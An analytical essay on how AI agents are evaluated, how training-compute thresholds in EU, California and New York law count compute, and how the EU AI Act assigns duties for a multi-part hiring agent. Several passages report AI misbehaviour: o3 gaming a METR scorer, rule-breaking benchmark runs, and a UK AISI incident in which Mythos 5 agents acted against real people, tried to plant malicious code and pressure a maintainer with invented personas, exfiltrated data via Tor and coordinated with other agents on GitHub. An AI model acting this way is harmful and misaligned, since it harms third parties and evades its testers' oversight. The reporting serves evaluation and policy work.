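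When an agent can delegate, the token budget needs to cover the whole delegation tree. If an evaluator tests one agent with 10 million tokens and a customer lets it start five subagents with 10 million each, the customer's version can use 60 million.

More tools don't always improve an agent's performance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In *When Agents Fail*, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI did worse when the researchers enlarged its library of skills from 200 to 900. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent will perform best with every available tool.

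A fair comparison between a team of agents and a single agent would give both the same number of tokens, because otherwise the team may win just by doing more work. None of the studies described here does this. Ding and colleagues held the scaffold fixed while turning delegation on and off, but delegation generally raised the cost. On the Morph leaderboard, adding a single subagent that searches code raised SWE-bench Pro scores by about two points, enough to put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but the subagent used additional tokens. In Vats and Golev's experiment, OpenHands-SDK, which can delegate to subagents, solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, against 38% for each of the other two scaffolds. But there were only eight such tasks, and OpenHands-SDK also has its own retry and verification steps.

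The comparison between one long run and ten short ones comes closest, since it holds the total number of tokens fixed. Ten short runs are a poor imitation of a team, though, because they share no information. The score also favours them by counting a task as solved if any of the ten gets it right, which leaves someone to recognise the right answer. Even so, the newest models gained less from splitting the budget than older ones did, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath when it was split. This is weak evidence that some of the benefit people see from agent teams comes from the extra tokens and would shrink if a single agent had them.

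**Models that evaluators tested separately.** The hiring agent combines laboratory A's model, a distilled model and a model from laboratory B. Suppose that each has passed a test on its own. The best evidence on how much we can infer about the combination comes from *When Agents Fail*. The paper predicted how often each pair of model and scaffold would finish cleanly by adding the model's average to the scaffold's average and subtracting the overall average. The predictions could be badly wrong on individual benchmarks. On AgentSkillOS, which tests whether agents choose suitable skills, Qwen3.6 finished cleanly 18.8 points more often than predicted in Codex CLI and 19.2 points less often in Pi CLI. Three models in a scaffold would probably be no easier to predict than one, although the experiment didn't test that.

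### How evaluators describe what they tested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes what it tests in varying detail. Its summary of hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos Preview plots success rates by model name. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, are more specific. They explain that AISI tested two versions of the weights under the name Mythos Preview, and that the later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. They also describe the scaffold, the budgets and the rules for submitting answers, so another evaluator could repeat most of the work.

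Souly, Kirk and colleagues also specify the model's role in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to take part in the research. The role belongs in the result because, as UK AISI explains, an alignment evaluation has to establish what a model will do when it has the chance, not only what it can do. Behavior probably depends more on the surroundings than capability does. A model's good behavior as a coding assistant is weak evidence of how the same weights behave when they are used to screen job applicants.

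When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's o3, the model gamed the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks, according to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka. METR had to decide whether to count those attempts as successes. Counting them would have put o3's score well above that of human experts. A reader who knows the model, scaffold and budget but not whether such attempts were counted could badly misread the score.

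Laboratories also describe the safeguards they removed. In its review of hacking tests by an outside partner, Anthropic notes that the models ran without the cyber safeguards included in its released models. The stated configuration was partly false in that case, because Claude was told it had no internet access when a misconfiguration had connected it.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

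A test that UK AISI ran in July 2026 illustrates why a finding about a configuration is different from a finding about a product. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how seven models tried to break into two simulated computer networks over 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking attempts.

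On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

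These figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about a fifth, included at least one such action. That rate describes Mythos 5 with open internet access, no classifiers and a very hard task, rather than Mythos 5 in general. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible without going beyond what the testers intended. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that the missing safeguards and the internet access were deliberate.

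AISI argues that these conditions don't reflect how the public gets access to frontier models, and that the tested configurations aren't commercially available. This is fair for most users, but less clearly so for the customers who have Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Some of those customers presumably also give it internet access, so the configuration AISI tested may be fairly close to the product they use, apart from the impossible-looking task.

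A test can be useful without being representative. AISI claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and a single run in an unusual configuration is enough to show that something is possible. Estimating how often it happens in ordinary use would require testing the configurations people ordinarily use.

The runs were also not fully separate. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. AISI had set up the runs separately, and no agent had started any of the others, so a delegation tree would show no connection between them. But because the agents shared work through GitHub, even the count of 122 runs slightly overstates the number of independent tests.

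### Three remedies

One response is to put every model in the same scaffold. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 14 models, using the same tools for all of them and no model-specific prompts or retry rules. This is the easiest way to get a comparison of models that looks fair, and it works reasonably well for tracking progress over time.

The same scaffold doesn't suit every model equally. If everybody had used Codex CLI for ClawMark, Kimi K2.7 would have looked very weak. Other settings, such as the reasoning budget, raise the same problem. Ye and colleagues gave each model the largest reasoning budget it offers. When they varied the budget, going from low to high added 23.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro on one measure of consistency but at most 3.7 to GPT-5.4. Running every model on a low budget would have been just as uniform, but would have put Gemini at a much greater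 disadvantage. Results from a common scaffold are also a poor guide to products, since hardly anyone sells an agent in the scaffold that a benchmark uses.

In elicitation, by contrast, the evaluator tries to bring out the most a model can do, using whatever scaffold, tools and budget that takes. This makes more sense for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker won't stick to the standard scaffold. But nobody knows how much elicitation is enough. McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because they used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search methods.

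Looking for the highest score also rewards cheating. Of the 312 runs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated most, ten broke the rules about which data the agent could use, including the seven with the highest scores. An evaluator has to read the best run before reporting it. The July test shows another drawback, because AISI had given the models internet access and removed the classifiers specifically to measure their full ability.

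Vats and Golev recommend reporting scores for the model and scaffold as a pair, rather than for the model alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest publishing a "Harness Card" with every score, listing the tools, budgets, context handling, retry rules, output checks, records kept and permissions. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes a similar template that also covers the "world" around the agent, such as the outside information it can reach or a program that checks its proofs. The paper also audits public reports of AI systems solving open mathematical problems and finds that they lack information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

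Reporting pairs is the most honest of the three approaches, and evidence from Hardy and colleagues suggests that current benchmarks measure pairs best. It should probably be the minimum for any published score. But a card describes one configuration, and a regulator can't use it to predict what will happen in the next one. There are far too many pairs to test them all, especially if each needs dozens of runs, and a scaffold that the model writes for itself during the job has no card in advance.

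A card for the hiring agent would presumably list laboratory B's model as one of the tools. Laboratory B could replace that model overnight, and the vendor's card would still look correct.

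## What does a training-compute threshold count?

Nobody can test every combination of model and scaffold, so legislators chose a measure they could use before any testing begins. That measure is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a company knows roughly how much compute a model will take because it has to budget for it in advance.

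For many large language models, a simple formula gives a reasonable estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The training-compute figure is for one set of weights, but developing those weights may have taken other computation. Other models may have written some of the training data, and the developer may have abandoned several earlier attempts. A threshold needs a rule for how much of this compute to count.

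### The thresholds now in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since August 2026.

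The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

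California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications (statute reproduced by Counsel Stack). Most of the law's duties apply only if the developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

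New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its definition of a frontier model now follows California's. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The legislature removed that clause in March 2026, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)).

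SB 53 has a gap when two companies split a model's training. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and an unrelated company continues the training with another 6 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer.

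### What goes into the total

The Commission says providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, with several exceptions. SB 53 is much less detailed. Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose a third set of rules in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which would count more compute than either.

| Computation | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
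| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data written by a model) | Yes, including samples the developer throws away | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Not mentioned | No, unless the developer recently released it itself |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Not mentioned | Yes, unless the teacher is a free, open model from somebody else |
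| Training a reward model (a model that grades another during training) | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | No, if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned | Yes, if they were part of the project |
| Safety testing | No | Not mentioned | No, if it only reduces risk |
| Running the finished model for customers | No | Not mentioned | No |

The Commission's treatment of compute spent on discarded work is a little odd. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the 10. If the whole batch turns out to be useless, none of it counts. The rule is less clear when a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best. The other four resemble the 90 rejected samples, but they also resemble failed experiments.

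The exception for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission allows it because nobody can reliably tell synthetic text on the internet from other text. But a developer could generate data for its own model, publish it, and argue that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months.

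Generating synthetic data can account for a large part of the total compute. Epoch AI, a research group that wrote about these rules with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that it took about a quarter of the pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which is an unusually high share. SB 53 leaves it unclear whether any of this compute would count toward the threshold.

The rules also treat models differently depending on how a developer combines them. If a company merges the weights of three models that each took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the Commission adds the three figures and gets 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If an orchestrator calls the same three models as subagents, each model's figure stays at 4 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

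### Modifying another company's model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes its provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too. The company has to document only its modification.

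Developers often keep their training compute secret, so under the guidelines, a modifier who doesn't know the original model's figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

Whether a company knows the original model's training compute can change whether it counts as a provider. Suppose it spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning a model that originally took 3 × 10²⁵. If it knows the original figure, its limit is 10²⁵ and it probably isn't a provider. If it doesn't know, it has passed the fallback limit and becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. The fallback effectively assumes that the original only just reached the threshold. This cautious assumption gives modifiers a good reason to find out the real figure.

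A model can also cross 10²⁵ FLOP without anyone becoming responsible for the result. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵. The second company adds 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold. The guidelines also don't explain how to add up several small modifications by different companies.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower figure for a related question, which is when fine-tuning should count towards a threshold at all. They started from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15). The loss varies by about 1% at random, so they looked for an improvement of 2%:

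0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

An extra 14.4% of compute should therefore produce a detectable improvement. They rounded this to 15% and would apply it to the combined compute of all rounds of fine-tuning. By the same formula, the Commission's threshold of one third would cut the loss by about 4%.

But some kinds of fine-tuning achieve much more per FLOP than this formula implies. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% through reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. DeepSeek did this to its own model, but an outside company could have made the same change and stayed below the one-third threshold. The Commission would then have to rely on the wider test of whether capabilities had changed significantly.

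California considered a simpler rule in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered any fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a fraction of an undisclosed figure, but it doesn't adjust for the size of the original model.

### Seven principles and the industry's rules

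Casper and colleagues set out seven principles for counting both the compute and the cost of a model:

1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including work that the finished model didn't strictly need.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others.
3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates when exact figures aren't available.
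5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Have separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger regulation.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

Casper and colleagues contrast these rules with those of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. By their account, the Forum would let the calculation depend on context and count only end-to-end training. It would exclude discarded branches of development, as well as recomputation, which means repeating a calculation because storing its result would take too much memory. Both sets of rules allow estimates. Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's other rules would let developers move large parts of a project into exempt categories.

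The Forum, which would exclude recomputation, has the better argument. Recomputation adds operations without making the model more capable, so counting it would mostly penalise developers with less memory. The Commission also excludes it. The case for counting discarded branches is stronger, because a company that trains several versions and keeps the best has used the extra compute to get a better model.

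The principle about cost addresses a real problem, because developers can replace compute with money. For example, they can pay people to write training data, which uses no compute, instead of generating it with models, which is cheaper but uses a lot. In New York's original law, a model had to pass a cost test as well as the compute test, so removing the cost test widened that part of the definition. Casper and colleagues want passing either test to be enough for a model to be covered.

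DeepSeek-V3's reported cost is an example of a misleading total. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for the model, which learned partly from the outputs of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. That total left out the cost of training R1, which DeepSeek didn't publish separately.

### A teacher and its student

In the hiring agent, the subagents run on a model distilled from laboratory A's main model. Suppose A used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the main model (the teacher) and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the smaller one (the student). The student's own training compute is 40% of the EU threshold. If the teacher's training also counts, the student's total is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the threshold, even though its weights and capabilities are the same.

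The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but not necessarily the compute used to run it to generate training data. Suppose the teacher has 200 billion parameters, and the student has 40 billion and is trained on about 17 trillion tokens. If the teacher generates a trillion of those tokens and A keeps them private, generating them adds 4 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 4.4 × 10²⁴, still well below the threshold.

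In another form of distillation, the teacher processes all of the student's training text, and the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. Processing 17 trillion tokens would take the teacher about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that compute counts, as it seems it should under the general rule, the total is about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds the threshold by much less than the 30% margin of error that the guidelines allow for estimates.

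Another part of the guidelines supports the opposite conclusion. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. If A's student is legally the same model as its teacher, it is above the threshold whatever its own compute total. If the student had a large pre-training run of its own, it is probably a separate model. A student that another company distils can, it seems, only be a separate model. The guidelines don't settle whether A's student is one too.

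Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. This may be harder in the EU than they expected, because under the later guidelines some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The guidelines give the example of a model used for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. Making the student is arguably such a process.

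New York's original law, signed in December 2025, would have covered the student more directly. If both figures are multiplied by ten to match the law's higher threshold, the teacher takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the student 4 × 10²⁵. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $100 million, so the student's training would cost roughly $40 million, far more than the law's $5 million minimum. The student would therefore have been a frontier model under the original law, but it isn't one under the amended version unless the teacher's compute also counts.

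But counting all of the teacher's compute toward every student would cover too many models. A student trained with only 10²³ FLOP would have a total of about 3.01 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the total for its much more capable sibling. If a company distilled ten students from one teacher, the same 3 × 10²⁵ would be counted ten times. This is the best argument for the Commission's exclusion, although it doesn't appear in the guidelines.

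Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. One covers every student whose teacher is above the threshold, but it has the same problem with very small students. The other lowers the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute saved. They estimate that distillation reduces compute by a factor of up to about ten, so the EU threshold for a distilled model would be 10²⁴. That would cover A's student but not the one trained with 10²³.

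A lower threshold seems the better of the two options, but a factor of ten is probably too much. Some of the evidence for that factor compares the sizes of students and teachers, not the compute needed to reach a given performance. In one comparison included in that evidence, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Lowering the threshold by that factor would put it at 4 × 10²⁴, exactly the training compute of A's student.

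### Compute at run time

A finished model needs about two operations per active parameter for every token it processes. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the sub-networks in use for that token are active.) With 100 billion active parameters, a token costs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If an orchestrator starts 100 subagents and each uses a million tokens, the cost is:

100 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

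No training-compute threshold counts run-time compute, so the result is the same whether the orchestrator starts one subagent or a hundred. The threshold passes this part of the test for a delegation-invariant definition only because of that exclusion.

Adding run-time compute to the training total wouldn't help. The 100 subagents use one 500,000th of the EU threshold, so a single run would barely change the total. Half a million such runs would add up to 10²⁵, so a popular but fairly weak model would eventually cross the threshold through use alone. A regulator would want to know how much more capable the model becomes when it can use more compute on one task.

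### Can inference compute replace training compute?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that more inference compute can partly make up for less training compute. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Such a model would be below every threshold now in law but would perform as well as one above them all. An operator couldn't afford this for every request, but could for a few important ones. Somebody looking for help with a biological weapon, for example, might only need good answers to a few questions.

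In August, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replied to this argument in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using data from public benchmark runs. The analysis groups models by training compute and compares the average score of the ten best runs at different token budgets. On all four main benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long texts, extra tokens helped less and less until scores levelled off. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at any given budget.

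Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla instead concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times as many tokens.

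Other estimates are in a similar range:

| Estimate | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ruiloba Portilla, stated rate | 10 times | 25 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond figures | 10 times | 14 times |
| Earlier Epoch AI study, as Ord reports it | 3 to 10 times | 10 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, in general | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |
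| Ord's example | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Ord and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on the rate at which using more tokens can make up for less training. If Ruiloba Portilla's two figures held over a thousandfold gap in training, closing it would take about 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's figure of 10,000. Their main disagreement is over whether performance would level off before that point. Ord accepts that current methods often reach a plateau, but expects companies to keep raising it. He notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

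Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely for now to match one trained with 10²⁷, at least on exam-style questions. Smaller gaps are easier to close. At the same rates, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ by using only three or four times as many tokens. The increase in compute may be even smaller, since Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens instead of operations. If the less-trained model is a third of the size, each of its tokens takes about a third as much compute, so generating 14 times the tokens takes only about five times the compute.

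The more-trained models also may not always stay ahead by as much. They tend to be newer, so some of their lead probably comes from better methods. Comparing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day, best avoids this problem. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

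The plateaus may not extend to agents. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the benchmarks are few and lean towards science and problems with checkable answers. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises ended before any model reached a plateau. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, in which a system makes many attempts and selects the best. A hundred subagents might do much of their work this way, so the evidence is weakest for systems where delegation matters most.

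**Inference used in training.** Ord's second concern, which Ruiloba Portilla finds harder to dismiss, is that a developer can give a model a large inference budget, train a new model to produce equally good answers without it, and repeat the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in roughly this way. A search through possible moves improved on the model's first guesses, and the model then learned to predict the moves the search selected. The final model played at a professional level even without the search.

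Ord stresses that this may not work nearly as well for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, because developers are making models smaller for their training compute and the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks has been falling about 73-fold a year. The 73-fold estimate is very uncertain, and the data can't show whether any laboratory is running such a loop. If one is, the EU rules would count the private training data from each round. SB 53 doesn't mention such data, so a developer in California could more easily argue that only the final training run counts.

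### The threshold as a first filter

A threshold is still useful for deciding which models regulators should examine first. Epoch AI points out that developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figure is comparable between companies. The strongest models are also likely to keep coming from the largest training projects. A student model that falls below the threshold usually needs a strong teacher model, which also had to be trained.

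*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises raising the threshold to 10²⁶ because 10²⁵ would include too many older models that probably pose little systemic risk. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ and knew of none above 10²⁶.

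Raising the threshold would save regulators work but make the distillation problem worse. At 10²⁶, laboratory A's teacher and its student would both be below the threshold. More efficient training methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing it twice a year. A change in either direction is easier to defend if the regulator has another way to cover models below the threshold.

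The EU can designate models that fall below its compute threshold, and California's definition has no equivalent. But the Commission first has to notice that a model deserves attention. Erben and colleagues propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They intend this as a way to catch false reports, but it should also find distilled models whose reports are accurate. A regulator could also ask every provider above the threshold to list the models it has distilled from its own, which would be easier than deciding how much of the teacher model's training compute to count.

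Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute, though he admits this would complicate the rules. It would probably also cover many new models, since most are trained to reason at length. Testing models with a large token budget seems a better use of the same effort, and the EU could act on the results through its power to designate models.

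Falling below the threshold shouldn't be treated as evidence that a model is safe, and even less as evidence that a system built from such models is safe. If laboratory B trained its model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the recruiter's agent called it a thousand times, being below the threshold would still show only that laboratory B used less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it.

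## Who has duties under the EU AI Act when an agent is built from several parts?

Under the EU AI Act, training compute affects only the duties of companies that provide models. Companies that turn models into systems and organisations that use those systems also have duties, most of which depend on what the system is for. For example, a hiring agent falls into the same legal category whether its models took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

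### Model providers, system providers and deployers

When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the Act regulates the model and the agent separately. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company that built the model has duties for the model, the company that built the agent has duties for the agent, and whoever uses the agent has separate duties as its deployer. One company can have all three roles.

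The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The most relevant here are those used in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include employment. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it is accurate and robust. Before selling the system, the provider also needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. A deployer has fewer duties, mainly to follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system and keep its logs.

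None of these high-risk duties apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most systems sold before the duties begin will come under them only if their design later changes significantly, under transitional rules in the Act that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) summarise. A vendor that sells a hiring agent in 2026 therefore has a strong interest in what counts as a significant change.

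### How the provider's duties move

A company can become the provider of a system that somebody else made. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current text, under which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
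- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

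A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using the software for promotion decisions too, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The paper belongs to a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft.

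Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the software for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on recent applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using the vendor's own settings. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one. How each change is classified depends largely on whether it was foreseen in the original assessment.

Vendors can therefore choose how broadly to write the assessment. If a vendor described its product as an agent that may start any subagent and write any program, very few later changes would be unforeseen. But the vendor would also have to show that an agent with that much freedom meets the requirements, which would be difficult.

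Schnurr would like official guidance to list the kinds of change that can matter. The suggested list includes distilling a model, adding tools, altering the scaffold, changing filters, rearranging human oversight, and rewriting a system prompt in a way that unlocks new capabilities. The one-third rule for modified models does not cover prompt changes, because they use no training compute. A company could therefore become the provider of a system by rewriting its prompt and still have no duties as a provider of the model.

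Providers could also make many small changes, none of them substantial on its own. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, could consider a periodic check on whether such changes add up to a substantial modification. A periodic check seems sensible for agents, whose prompts and tools change often, though it would add work for companies whose changes are minor even together.

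### The hiring agent

The vendor is the provider of the orchestrator, and the recruiter is a deployer. Laboratory A is the provider of the main model, and also of the smaller model if it did the distilling. Nannini and colleagues class recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejections as high-risk, with the full set of duties.

The roles would be different if the recruiter had built the agent. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that takes a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even if it hasn't altered the technology. An employer's role is less clear if its HR staff use an ordinary office assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If that counts as changing the assistant's purpose, many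 employers will become providers without realising it.

**A subagent created at run time.** The Act's duties for providers begin when someone supplies a system for the EU market or puts one into service, which includes a company's first use of a system it made for itself. Nobody supplies the hiring agent's subagents separately. They start inside a product the recruiter already has, so the most natural reading is that they are part of the vendor's system and the vendor is their provider too.

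Duties are harder to assign if the orchestrator gives a subagent something the vendor never assessed, such as a tool for analysing interview videos. That looks like a substantial modification. But Article 25 transfers duties to a company or person who makes such a change. The orchestrator is neither, and the recruiter only asked it to fill a vacancy. The vendor presumably remains the provider, even though the system no longer matches the one it assessed.

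The Act allows a system to keep learning after sale if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. A vendor could rely on this provision by giving its subagents a fixed list of permitted tools. Without a limit like this, the vendor may be unable to sell the agent lawfully once the high-risk rules begin. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

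Laboratory B has to cooperate with the vendor whether its model counts as part of the vendor's system or as an outside tool. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component "used or integrated" in it. The July amendments added AI models to that list. The agreement has to cover the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

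One remaining gap arises when an orchestrator finds a scoring service on the internet during a run, because no written agreement covers that service. It is also unclear whether Laboratory B would still have to cooperate if it prohibited customers from using its model for hiring. Schnurr points out that such a prohibition can release an original provider from helping its successor, but the rule on suppliers contains no matching exception.

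If laboratory B replaces its model, the vendor's product will behave differently even though the vendor has changed nothing. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital, where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. A routine update to the first system can make the alarms less reliable without amounting to a substantial modification of either system. The Act doesn't appear to require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and it has few rules on how companies should tell each other about changes. The vendor would benefit from requiring advance notice of new versions in its agreement with B.

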